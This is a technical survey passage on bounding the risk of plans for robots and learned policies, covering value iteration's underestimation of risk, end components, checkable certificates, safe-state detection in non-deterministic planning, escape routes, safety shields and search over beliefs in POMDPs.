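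An upper bound on the lowest risk proves only that some policy is that safe. If the inland path carries a risk of 0.1%, a planner can correctly bound the lowest risk at 0.1% and still return the ledge walk, whose risk is 2%. If a lower bound on the lowest risk exceeds the budget, however, no plan can pass.

A planner may compute nearly exact bounds and still produce a useless policy. In an example by Brázdil and colleagues, the planner wants to maximise the probability of reaching a goal. Action $a$ leads to the goal or to a dead end, with probability 1/2 each. Action $b$ leads to the dead end with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves the agent in place, so it never reaches the goal. One backup sets both bounds for $a$ to 0.5. Two backups lower the upper bound for $b$ from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5625. The best probability is now correctly bounded between 0.5 and 0.5625, so a search with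 a tolerance of 0.1 stops. But $b$ still has the higher upper bound, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest upper bound would never reach the goal.

The lower bound would have selected $a$. When the planner maximises a probability of success, the lower bound plays the role that the upper bound plays for costs, since the agent can be sure of achieving at least that probability. The algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues returns only the two bounds, and they don't cover how to extract a policy. An operator who wants a certificate for a particular plan should therefore fix the policy and compute an upper bound for it alone. This is also easier, because with no actions to choose between, each backup is a plain average.

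### Why value iteration understates risk

Value iteration, the default method in the model checkers PRISM and Storm, assigns 1 to every target state and 0 to every other state, then updates the values in rounds. If the targets are unsafe states, a state's value after $k$ rounds is the probability of entering one within $k$ steps. This probability never decreases as $k$ grows, so the values approach the probability of ever entering an unsafe state from below. The program usually stops when a round changes no value by more than a small threshold.

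For example, an agent might move from its current state to an unsafe state with probability $10^{-7}$, move to a safe exit with the same probability, and otherwise stay where it is. The agent eventually leaves, and the two exits are equally likely, so the risk is 0.5. The first round raises the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. If the program stops when the value changes by less than $10^{-6}$, it stops after this round and reports a risk of $10^{-7}$, which is too low by a factor of five million.

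The small change shows only that the value is moving slowly. The value would exceed a risk budget of 5% only after about 527,000 rounds. With a threshold of $10^{-8}$, the program stops after 11.5 million rounds and reports a risk of 0.45. Another common rule compares the change with the value itself. With a relative threshold of $10^{-6}$, the program would stop after about 912,000 rounds and report a risk of 0.083.

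This error also occurs in real model checkers. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm on a small model where the correct probability is 0.75. With a threshold of $10^{-6}$, both returned 0.7248, and with $10^{-8}$ the result was 0.7497. They also cite earlier work that found the problem in practical benchmarks. In theory, a program could calculate in advance a number of rounds that is certain to be enough, but Brázdil and colleagues consider that number far too pessimistic for most models.

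An underestimate is dangerous when the target is a catastrophe, because it makes the plan look safer than it is. If the target were the goal, the same error would be harmless, since the plan would only look worse than it is. The error also depends on the unlimited horizon. Over 100 steps, the risk from the slow state is only about $10^{-5}$, and 100 rounds compute it exactly, apart from rounding.

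### End components

To avoid stopping too early, the planner can also compute an upper bound, starting from 1, and continue until the two bounds are close. In many models they never get close. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two actions. "Cross" leads to a fall or to the goal, with probability 0.5 each, and "wait" leaves the robot where it is. The highest risk of any policy is 0.5. A backup of the upper bound gives crossing a score of 0.5, but it gives waiting a score of 1, because waiting leads back to the junction, whose current bound is 1. The backup keeps the larger score, so the bound stays at 1 however often the planner repeats it.

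The junction is a small end component, a group of states in which a policy can remain forever while still being able to move between any two of them. Larger end components have the same effect. In an example by Brázdil and colleagues, two states lead to each other, and each keeps an upper bound of 1 because the other's bound is 1. The planners in the previous section avoided this problem because every step had a positive cost, so each pass through a loop added to the total cost, whereas waiting adds nothing to risk.

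The remedy is to collapse the group into one state. The planner deletes the actions that keep the agent inside and retains those that may lead out. It then adds a "remain" action to represent a policy that never leaves. Remaining has a risk of 0 if the group contains no unsafe state and 1 if it does, since some policy inside the group is then certain to reach that state. At the junction, crossing now scores 0.5 and remaining scores 0, so the first backup lowers the upper bound to 0.5. Collapsing does not change the highest risk, because a policy can get from any state in the group to any other with probability 1, so they all have the same highest risk.

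The collapse is also needed to compute the lowest risk at the junction. That risk is 0, since a robot that waits forever never falls, but without the collapse the upper bound would stay at 0.5. A fixed policy can also keep the bound from tightening. If the policy always waits, each backup leaves the junction's bound unchanged. In this case, the planner can search the graph for states from which the policy cannot reach an unsafe state, and set their risk to 0 before starting the backups.

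### Bounding risk in part of the model

Finding every end component in advance requires the whole model, which may have millions of states. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, adapted Bounded RTDP to find them during the search. With unsafe states as targets, the algorithm bounds the highest risk of any policy. It still simulates runs from the start state and backs up both bounds along them in reverse order, but each run now takes an action with the highest upper bound. The upper bound starts at 1 and the lower bound at 0, except that both are 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe final states. If a run grows too long, the algorithm stops it, looks for end components among the states visited so far, collapses them and begins a new run.

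The action with the highest upper bound could still turn out to be the most dangerous. Following it either confirms the danger and raises the lower bound, or shows that the upper bound was too high. The search for end components is reliable even though the program has seen only part of the model, because it accepts a group of states only if the program has visited all of them and none of the group's internal actions can lead outside.

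The bounds are correct at every moment, and the algorithm finishes with probability 1. The 2024 revision allows almost any rule for choosing which states to update, as long as the search keeps returning to every state that the most promising actions can reach. Updating every state in every round is also allowed.

For a horizon of $b$ steps, the user can add a step counter to each state. This multiplies the number of states by $b + 1$, although the search may need only a few of them. The counter also removes the problem of end components, because it rises with every step, so a run can't return to an earlier state. The 2014 paper also has a version for unknown transition probabilities, which learns from sampled runs and gives bounds that hold only with high probability.

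The experiments compared three ways of choosing the next state in a simulated run: sampling it according to the model's probabilities, favouring states whose bounds are far apart, or taking the possible next states in turn. The baseline was PRISM's fastest engine, running ordinary value iteration. The table gives average times in seconds for the largest version of each benchmark. The mer benchmark appears twice, with two values of a probability $q$ in the model.

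| Benchmark | States | PRISM | Model probabilities | Wide gaps | In turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 71.5 | 3.89 | 3.73 |
| wlan | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| firewire | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 9.29 | 7.90 | 7.39 |
| mer, $q = 0.0001$ | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 67.3 | 2.41 | 4.42 |
| mer, $q = 0.9999$ | 26,583,064 | 246.6 | 10.9 | 2.84 | 6.79 |

The version that favours wide gaps was 31 to 193 times as fast as PRISM in these cases, although it computed two bounds and PRISM computed only one. On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. On wlan, PRISM's time rose from 7 to 83 seconds as the model grew from 345,000 to 5 million states, while the new algorithm took about half a second at every size.

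The two mer rows matter most for safety. The version that samples states according to their model probabilities took six times as long with $q = 0.0001$ as with $q = 0.9999$, because it seldom visited some states it needed to close the gap. Failures are often similarly rare. The result still accounts for them, since an unvisited state keeps its upper bound of 1, but the search may take a long time to rule them out.

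PRISM's early stopping caused no errors on the four benchmarks, but four is a small sample. In the revision, Brázdil and colleagues report later experience with PET, a tool that implements the method. PET is several orders of magnitude faster on some families of models, but on others it has to explore practically the whole model and saves nothing.

Szekeres and colleagues reduce the work further by merging states that allow the same actions. Their example has two variables, $x$ and $y$, and only one command tests $y$, when $x$ is 2. A state with $x = 0$ can therefore stand for every value of $y$. The program separates merged states only when it finds an action that some of them allow and others don't. It does this as it explores, so a search that stops early can leave more states merged.

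### Three sound versions of value iteration

When the whole model fits in memory, the program can back up all states together. Three versions of value iteration do this and still give a sound upper bound.

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed independently, first collapses all end components, then backs up a lower bound that starts at 0 and an upper bound that starts at 1. It stops when the bounds are close enough and returns their midpoint. It is reliable but can be slow. It took roughly 300,000 rounds to give the correct answer on the model for which PRISM and Storm had returned 0.7248.

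Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration gets its upper bound from two quantities that it tracks for each undecided state $s$. One is $x_k(s)$, the probability of reaching a target within $k$ steps, and the other is $y_k(s)$, the probability of still being undecided after $k$ steps. Suppose the policy is fixed, and let $r$ be the highest risk of any undecided state. For the state with that risk, the unexpanded-state calculation gives $r \le x_k + y_k\, r$, because a run that is still undecided must be in some state whose risk is at most $r$. Solving for $r$ gives

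$$r \;\le\; \frac{x_k}{1 - y_k}.$$

The program doesn't know which state has the highest risk, so it uses the largest value of this fraction over all undecided states as an upper bound. The smallest value is a lower bound on the risk of every undecided state. For the slow state with two exits of $10^{-7}$, one round gives $x_1 = 10^{-7}$ and $y_1 = 1 - 2 \times 10^{-7}$. The fraction is exactly 0.5, so both bounds already equal the true risk.

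The method needs an extra precaution when the policy isn't fixed, because the action that maximises the probability may change as the upper bound falls. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the true value is 0.5, but applying the fraction to the actions selected so far would give an "upper bound" of 0.29. The algorithm therefore also computes how far the upper bound can fall before a different action becomes better. That limit is 0.75 in this example, so the algorithm doesn't lower the bound below 0.75 in that round.

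Optimistic value iteration, which Brázdil and colleagues describe in their revision, computes only the lower bound until the values seem to have settled. It then guesses an upper bound, for instance by adding the tolerance to every value, and tests the guess with further backups. If a backup doesn't raise the guess in any state, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, the program continues from the lower bound. For the slow state, the first guess would be $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which the test correctly rejects because a backup raises it to about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

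The next table shows what each method does with the slow state when the tolerance is $10^{-6}$.

| Method | Source of the upper bound | Rounds | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | None | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Interval iteration | Backups starting from 1 | 65.6 million | 0.5 |
| Sound value iteration | The fraction $x_k/(1-y_k)$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | A guess that passes the test | 65.6 million | 0.5 |

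Sound value iteration does unusually well on this example. Across 130 benchmark instances, Quatmann and Katoen found it about 20% faster than interval iteration on average. It needed fewer rounds on almost all the instances and did particularly well on those that required many rounds. A variant that processes the model one connected part at a time was nearly as fast as ordinary value iteration, so speed is a weak reason for accepting an unsound answer.

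Optimistic value iteration is also quite efficient in practice, according to Brázdil and colleagues. But neither it nor sound value iteration works with their partial search, because sound value iteration has to update all states together and optimistic value iteration lacks the running upper bound that guides the simulated runs. A user whose model is too large to build still needs the partial search.

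### Certificates that a separate program can check

An operator doesn't have to trust the program that computed a bound. Along with the plan, the planner can supply a number $u(s)$ for each state, and a separate and much simpler program can check three conditions. Every $u(s)$ must be at least 0, it must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and in every other state it must satisfy

$$u(s) \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, u(s').$$

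If the conditions hold, the risk of policy $\pi$ from any state $s$ is at most $u(s)$. The inequality is the monotone condition from the previous section, applied to a fixed policy with zero step costs, so Hansen's argument still applies. Taking another step never increases the average value of $u$. Since $u$ is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states, the probability of entering an unsafe state from $s$ cannot exceed $u(s)$.

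For the ledge, a suitable certificate is $u = 0.001k$ when $k$ steps remain. The next step leads to a fall with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves $k - 1$ steps, so the right-hand side is

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.001(k-1) \;=\; 0.001k - 0.000001(k-1),$$

which never exceeds $0.001k$. This proves that the risk of the 20-step walk is at most 2%, and anyone can verify it by hand. To cover every possible policy, the program would check the inequality for every action, not only for the one that the policy takes.

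An unfinished search can also produce a certificate. The planner sets $u(s) = 1$ for each unexpanded state, where the inequality holds automatically as long as no value exceeds 1, so the checker needs to examine only the expanded part of the model. The checker also doesn't need to collapse end components. If a policy waits at the junction forever, $u = 0$ passes there because the condition is $0 \ge 0$. End components can prevent repeated backups from finding a tight bound, but they can't cause an incorrect bound to pass the check.

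The corresponding check for a lower bound is unsound. At the same junction, a "lower bound" of 1 passes the check because $1 \le 1$, although the robot never falls. A certificate for a lower bound must also show that the policy cannot loop forever. Approving a plan requires only the upper bound.

Rounding can still cause a mistake if the checker uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. For the slow state, suppose the planner proposes the valid bound $u = 0.5 + 10^{-9}$. A backup lowers it by only $2 \times 10^{-16}$. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers of this size are about $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ apart, so rounding could hide the difference or reverse it. For the same reason, the checker could accept an invalid bound slightly below 0.5.

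A checker that stores all values as exact fractions avoids the problem. Exact arithmetic would be slow in a search that repeats millions of backups, but the checker performs only one backup per state. Computing the exact risk from scratch is harder. Linear programming can do it in principle, but according to Brázdil and colleagues it often performs worse than other methods once a model has more than a few thousand states.

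## Checking that failure can always be avoided

A plan with a 2% risk is within a 5% limit, but some operators will reject any plan that could end in catastrophe, however unlikely. They require that no possible outcome of the agent's actions leads to an unsafe state. To check this, the planner needs a list of each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

This setting is called fully observable non-deterministic planning. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives a non-empty set $T(s,a)$ of states that may come next. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) calls the states that the agent must never enter "fail states". Earlier sections called them unsafe states. The unsafe region is larger, because it contains every state from which no policy is guaranteed to avoid a fail state. For example,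 a car too close to a wall to brake in time is in the unsafe region even before it crashes. All states outside the region are safe.

The planner can compute the region with a value $V(s)$ that is 1 inside it and 0 outside. Fail states have the value 1, and every other state satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\; \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s').$$

This equation takes the maximum over outcomes instead of the average used in the equation for risk, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. The planner starts with 1 in the fail states and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the backup until no value changes. Each value can only switch from 0 to 1, so in a finite model the changes always end. The result is then exact, whereas value iteration understates risk because it is stopped early.

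On the ledge, every step may end in a fall. If the robot can stand still without danger, each point on the ledge is a safe state, because the robot can avoid a fall by waiting there forever and isn't required to reach a goal. If it can't, the whole ledge is in the unsafe region. In both cases, a policy that walks the ledge fails the check.

### Deciding whether a safe policy exists

Schmalz and Jain want to test learned policies, such as neural networks trained by trial and error, which come with no guarantee. When a test run ends in a fail state, the tester wants to know which states along the run were still safe. This requires an algorithm that decides whether any safe policy exists from a given state.

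Schmalz and Jain's Prop-U algorithm works backwards from the fail states. It marks an action as unsafe if any of its outcomes is unsafe, and a state as unsafe if all its actions are. The running time grows linearly with the number of transitions. But a short problem description can define exponentially many fail states, and on the test problems the algorithm ran out of memory while listing them. A version that stored sets of states more compactly also ran out of memory after a few steps.

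TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm, searches forwards from the state being checked. It tries an action, examines all its outcomes, and moves on to the next action if any outcome is unsafe. If a path returns to a state still under examination, the algorithm provisionally accepts the loop, because a run that circles forever never fails. This is fast when safe loops are common. However, the algorithm can't record a state as safe until it has finished examining the loop that contains it, so it may examine the same state many times. Schmalz and Jain construct a task with $d$ layers and $2d+2$ states in which it has to follow $2^d$ paths. With 30 layers, the task has only 62 states, but the algorithm has to follow more than a billion paths.

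Their new algorithm, iPI, also searches forwards, but it examines each state at most once per pass:

1. Put the actions in each state in a fixed order, and mark the fail states as unsafe.
2. Starting from the state in question, take the first action in each state and examine all its outcomes. Provisionally accept any unmarked state that this pass has already visited.
3. If an outcome is marked, try the next action. If every action has a marked outcome, mark the state itself.
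4. Stop if the starting state is marked, since no safe policy exists, or if the pass found no marked states, since the chosen actions then form a safe policy. Otherwise, keep the marks and begin another pass.

A loop can make a second pass necessary. Suppose one action at the start leads to X and another leads to Y. The only action in X leads to Y or to a fail state, and the only action in Y leads back to X. The first pass goes from the start to X and then to Y, where it provisionally accepts the return to X. It then finds that X can also lead to the fail state, so it marks X. Back at the start, it tries the other action and accepts Y because it has already visited Y, even though Y leads to X, which is now marked. The second pass corrects this by marking Y and then the start. Every pass that doesn't settle whether failure can be avoided marks at least one new state, so there can't be more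 passes than states.

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI with TarjanSafe on block stacking, transport and control problems with up to 80 integer variables. The two algorithms performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost all the states within a second. They then added a problem based on the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly past obstacles forever. When a safe policy existed, iPI's running time grew exponentially more slowly than TarjanSafe's. When none existed, there was no significant difference, because a search can often prove a state unsafe without following every path. Trying the learned policy's preferred actions first didn't help, because sorting the actions took more time than it saved.

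When iPI finds a safe policy, it also provides a certificate that lists the states the policy can reach and the action it takes in each. To check the certificate, a separate program only has to confirm that the list contains no fail state and that every outcome of every listed action is also on the list. The certificate covers only the policy that iPI found, not the learned one.

### Whether a policy could have avoided its failure

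A failed run doesn't prove that the policy is at fault, because the failure may have been unavoidable from the start. In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues therefore define a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better. Proving that a state is a bug can be as hard as solving the planning problem, so they look for test oracles, which need less computation and confirm some bugs but not all.

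An upper (pessimistic) bound on the cost of the best plan can confirm that a policy has a bug, but a lower (optimistic) bound doesn't help. If a policy's plan costs 50 from some state and an upper bound shows that the best plan costs at most 40, the policy wastes at least 10 and the state is a bug. A lower bound of 20 can't confirm a bug, since the best plan might also cost 50. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that comparing the bounds at two different states doesn't help either, because any bug confirmed that way would also follow from the upper bound alone.

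To blame a policy for a failure, the tester has to find another policy that would have avoided the fail state. If the tester finds no way to avoid failure even with an optimistic bound, the failure was unavoidable and the tested policy is not to blame.

Steinmetz and colleagues ran experiments on plan cost and reaching a goal, but not on fail states. One of their oracles tries every alternative for the first two steps and then returns to the original policy. In six domains where every action can be undone, so every failure to reach the goal was avoidable, this oracle confirmed that between 20% and 98% of the failures were avoidable. A failure that it doesn't confirm as avoidable may therefore still be avoidable.

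*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to fail states and introduces TarjanSafe for this purpose. It also distinguishes a bug from a fault. If a car turns a corner and accelerates into a wall 27 steps later, its state at the corner was already a bug, because the policy was going to crash the car even though the crash could have been avoided. The fault is the decision that may take the car from a safe state into the unsafe region.

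Their test program looks for failures by choosing the outcomes that seem to bring the agent closest to a fail state, which found many more failures than choosing outcomes at random. TarjanSafe then found faults in 86% of the failed runs, almost always exactly one per run. The researchers also tested whether changing at most one decision per run could have kept the policy safe. For a considerable share of the avoidable failures, one change was not enough. When one was enough, proving it often took longer than finding a safe policy with no limit on changes, because the unlimited search could use a safe loop.

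This pipeline finds mistakes but does not certify a policy. In the block-stacking problems, for example, it found no unsafe runs, which doesn't prove that there were none.

### Keeping an escape route

A robot in motion may have to choose its next action before it can check a whole policy. Real-time search algorithms plan for a fixed time, commit to one or more actions, and plan again while the robot carries them out. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) shows that this often leads to dead ends, states from which the agent can't reach the goal. On a racetrack test problem, a heuristic based on distance favours high speed, so the car may be going too fast to stop by the time the planner detects an obstacle.

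To prevent this, the user identifies some states as safe, such as any state in which the car is stationary. The planner then commits to an action only if it has found a route from the resulting state to a safe state.

The simplest version searches every route of up to $k$ steps before it looks for the goal. It keeps the agent safe if the agent starts with an escape route, every state with an escape route leads to another such state within $k$ steps, and the planner has time to complete the search. The step limit makes the planner cautious. If the car can reduce its speed by only one unit per step, a planner that looks 10 steps ahead can't approve a speed that takes 11 steps to brake from.

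A more efficient algorithm, SafeRTS, alternates between searching for the goal and searching for an escape route from the most promising state found so far. If it finds no escape route within its search budget, it doubles the budget and resumes the search for the goal. On the racetrack and in a grid full of moving obstacles, SafeRTS reached the goal in every test. The standard algorithm crashed in some runs, even when it could examine 1,000 states before each decision. Another version, which only noted the safe states it happened to find while searching for the goal, couldn't reliably keep the agent safe.

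Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS always reaches the goal in a finite, deterministic model if the start and goal are safe and the agent can wait in every safe state and reach the goal from it. They also prove that no real-time algorithm can be safe in every domain. In their example, a path forks into two branches that look identical as far as the planner can search in the time available. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, so the planner has to guess.

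Cserna (2019), in *Real-Time Planning for Robots*, explains why it is more practical to look for escape routes than for dead ends. One safe successor is enough to prove that a state has an escape route, but proving that a state is a dead end requires showing that all its successors are dead ends. He measures how much search it takes to find escape routes in a simulated airspace where speed increases with altitude and 5% of the cells contain obstacles. At altitude 3, 95% of states have an escape route, and finding one requires examining 4 states on average. At altitude 19, only 6% have one, and the average rises to 68 states.

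The escape route can use actions that would be unacceptable in normal operation. In a driving simulation, Cserna limits ordinary braking to a comfortable level but allows harder braking in the emergency plan, which the car will rarely carry out. The car can then drive faster on average than one that always plans to stop comfortably.

All these proofs assume that each action has only one possible outcome. If actions can go wrong, the agent needs a policy that reaches safety whatever happens, not just a single route.

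### Shields with a backup policy

A shield is a filter that permits only certain actions in each state. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes model predictive shielding, which relies on a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a halt. The backup policy has much the same role as the fallback policy in Bounded RTDP. When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there for $N$ steps. If the simulation ends in a state where the agent can remain safely, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

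Suppose a robot moves at 3 cells per step and can change its speed by 1 before each move. There are 6 free cells between it and a wall. If the robot keeps its speed, it moves 3 cells and has 3 left. It can then brake, moving 2 cells and then 1, and stop just before the wall, so the shield allows the action. If it speeds up to 4, it moves 4 cells and has 2 left, but it needs $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ to stop. The shield rejects this action, and the backup policy brakes.

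The proof of safety is by induction. The agent starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover, and every action that the shield allows leads to another such state. If the shield rejects an action, the agent follows the backup policy, which also keeps it in such states.

The backup policy can keep the agent from completing its task, for example by braking at all obstacles even when it could steer around them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a planner that looks 5 steps ahead for the most rewarding actions that keep recovery possible. In eight benchmarks with moving obstacles, their shield intervened about 76% less often than the ordinary version. The paper gives averages of 24.7 and 124.1 interventions per episode, although the individual results in its table average 21.3 and 90.4. Both versions guarantee that no violation occurs in the model, so the benefit of fewer interventions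 is better performance on the task, not greater safety. The planning takes about 0.4 seconds per intervention step in an unoptimised program.

A shield can also allow a small risk. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a backup policy to make a violation as unlikely as possible. At step $t$, their shield allows an action if the risk of a violation from taking it and then following the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$. The limits $\epsilon_t$ must sum to at most $\epsilon$, the total risk allowed. The method also handles rules that depend on the past, such as requiring a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, by including the relevant history in the state.

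Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup policy alone would meet that budget from every starting state. This condition is too weak. Take a two-step task with a 5% budget, split into allowances of 2.5% per step. Suppose the safest action carries a 4% risk in the first step and no risk in the second. A backup policy that takes these actions has a total risk of 4%, which is within the budget. The shield rejects every proposal in the first step, so the agent takes the backup action, with its 4% risk. In the second step, the shield can allow an action with a 2% risk, which brings the total to $1 - 0.96 \times 0.98 = 5.9\%$. The induction supports a weaker bound, which is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances. An operator can keep this bound within the budget by setting smaller allowances.

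In four test environments with known transition probabilities, the method earned a higher average reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides the risk budget among possible next states. In one of them, it stayed safe in 95.1% of episodes, below the target of 96%. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to sampling error.

When the probabilities are unknown, the method can estimate them from experience. The computed risk over $H$ steps is off by at most $\epsilon'$ if the estimated distribution for every state and action is within $\epsilon'/H$ of the true one in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). The theoretical number of observations needed for each state and action grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2$ times the number of states. For 20 steps and an error of 0.1%, $(H/\epsilon')^2$ alone is 400 million.

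### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

A proof that covers every listed outcome doesn't depend on how likely each one is. If ice makes falls on the ledge more likely, the computed risk of the walk rises, but the unsafe region stays the same. The list may include outcomes that never occur, as in the deliberately permissive models that verification engineers use. At worst, the extra outcomes make the planner reject a usable plan. The proof holds in the true environment as long as the list includes every outcome that can occur in the states the policy reaches, and the list of fail states is complete.

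A single missing outcome can invalidate the proof. If the model leaves out a fall that happens with probability 0.001 per step, the planner would certify that the robot can never fall, although its risk of falling over 1,000 steps is 63%. A probabilistic model with the same omission would be just as wrong, but it would give a probability that a small correction could adjust, while the non-deterministic planner would report only that the robot can never fall.

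Shields and real-time planners that assume deterministic actions are especially vulnerable to model errors, because they list only one outcome per action. In the braking example, the shield allows the robot to continue at speed 3 with 3 free cells ahead. If the brakes then fail once, the robot crosses all 3 cells and hits the wall on its next move. A shield that required 6 free cells at that speed would protect the robot from one such failure. However, if the model allowed the brakes to fail any number of times in a row, no distance would be enough, and the robot could never move towards a wall.

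The engineer therefore has to leave out some outcomes, usually because they seem too unlikely to matter. This is a judgement about probability, even though the model contains no probabilities. If she can show that the omitted outcomes have a combined probability of at most $q$ at each step, the risk over $n$ steps is at most $nq$. But showing this requires evidence about probabilities, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

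Checking again before each action gives some protection. If an unexpected outcome leaves the robot in a state from which it can still recover, the shield continues from that state instead of the predicted one. This works only if the robot can tell which state it is in.

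## Plans made without seeing the full state

A robot that can't tell which state it is in has to plan from its sensor readings. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to the Markov decision process a set of observations and the probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$ of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After each action and observation, it updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

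$$b'(s') \;\propto\; Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Suppose the robot at the ledge can't see whether the rock is icy. The model gives a 20% chance of ice, and the walk has a risk of 2% on dry rock and 30% on ice. Walking without checking therefore has a risk of 7.6%, which exceeds the 5% budget. But the robot has a sensor. If there is ice, the sensor detects it with 80% probability, and if the rock is dry, it gives a false alarm with 10% probability. The robot plans to take one reading, then walk if the sensor reports no ice and otherwise take the inland path.

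| Ledge | Sensor report | Probability | Action | Risk in this case | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No ice | 0.72 | Walk | 2% | 1.44% |
| Icy | No ice | 0.04 | Walk | 30% | 1.20% |
| Dry | Ice | 0.08 | Inland | 0% | 0% |
| Icy | Ice | 0.16 | Inland | 0% | 0% |

The total risk is 2.64%, so the plan passes. If the sensor reports no ice, the robot's belief in ice falls from 20% to $0.04/0.76$, or 5.3%, and the risk of the walk is then 3.5%.

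A belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a planner can treat a POMDP as a Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner can't store separate bounds for each.

### Heuristic search over beliefs

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which dates from 2004, solves this problem by making each bound apply to many beliefs at once. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes it for an agent that maximises discounted reward, so the lower bound is the one a policy is guaranteed to achieve.

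The lower bound is a set $\Gamma$ of vectors. Each vector $\alpha$ lists the expected reward of one plan from every possible state. From belief $b$, the plan earns the average of these numbers weighted by the belief, and the lower bound is the best such average:

$$V_L(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

The planner stores the upper bound as a set of beliefs with a value for each, and interpolates between them. If the upper bound is 20 when the ledge is certainly dry and 10 when it is certainly icy, then it is 18 when the probability of ice is 20%. The interpolated value is still an upper bound because an agent that plans optimally does at least as well on average when it knows whether there is ice as when it has to guess.

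The planner computes its initial lower bound by assuming that the agent always repeats the same action and is in the worst state at every step. It computes its initial upper bound by solving the problem as if the agent could see the state. The search then follows paths of beliefs much as Bounded RTDP follows paths of states, except that it always picks the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds instead of drawing one at random.

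With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a gap between the bounds $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ when carried back to the start. The search can therefore end a path once the gap there is at most $\epsilon\gamma^{-t}$, a limit that grows with depth, and still bring the gap at the start down to $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an initial gap of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, no path needs more than 90 steps. Smith and Simmons use this fact to prove that the algorithm finishes. The policy it returns follows the lower bound, and its expected reward lies between the two bounds.

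### Why discounting distorts risk

To bound a probability with HSVI, the engineer can set the reward to 1 for reaching a target state and 0 otherwise. But the bounds then apply to the discounted probability, which gives less weight to later arrivals. Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, measured the effect with SARSOP, a similar algorithm. In one test, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, but doesn't know its exact starting cell. The best possible probability of success is about 0.78. With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP's bounds were 0.028 and 0.049. If the target had been a catastrophe, the upper bound would have wrongly suggested that the risk was within a 5% limit.

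A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the error but can stall the search. At 0.99999, SARSOP solved the grid problem almost exactly in under a second. With the same factor, in a problem where a robot has to refuel on its way to the target, the bounds were still 0.20 and 0.98 at the 15-minute limit. The correct value was 0.672.

### Search without a discount

Ho and colleagues adapt HSVI to bound the highest probability of ever reaching a target. They keep its two kinds of bounds but remove the discount, which requires several changes to the search:

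- The permitted gap no longer grows with depth, so a path might never end. The algorithm limits the length of each path and raises the limit when the bounds stop improving.
- It stores beliefs in a graph and merges identical ones. A search path avoids returning to a belief it has already visited.
- Actions and observations that the search has seldom tried get a bonus.
- End components can keep the upper bounds from falling, as in fully observed problems. The algorithm therefore recomputes these bounds at regular intervals. It holds the beliefs at the edge of the graph at their current upper bounds, resets all the others to their lower bounds, and repeats the backups until the values stop rising.

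The paper proves that the optimal probability lies between the two bounds, but the proof for the upper bound assumes that the recomputation has fully converged. The recomputed values rise towards the answer from below, so a program that stops after a small change could return an "upper bound" that is too low, as ordinary value iteration does. An operator can test for this with one more backup of every belief inside the graph. If no value rises, the bounds are valid.

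Ho and colleagues also prove that the lower bound converges to the optimum if some optimal policy needs only finite memory, but they have no such proof for the upper bound. The convergence proof also requires the search to cover every action, whereas in the experiments it covered only actions whose upper bound was within 0.1 of the best. The bounds are still valid under this restriction.

The table compares the results with the upper bound from an earlier program that explores beliefs breadth-first.

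| Benchmark | States | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message protocol | 125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | under 1 s | 0.125 |
| Grid, 20 by 20 | 401 | 0.782 | 0.783 | 33 s | 1.0 |
| Refuelling, 8 by 8 | 470 | 0.445 | 0.446 | 20 s | 0.509 |
| Drone with short-range vision | 1,226 | 0.884 | 0.957 | 2 hours | 0.942 |
| Rock sampling | 6,553 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.8 s | 0.75 |
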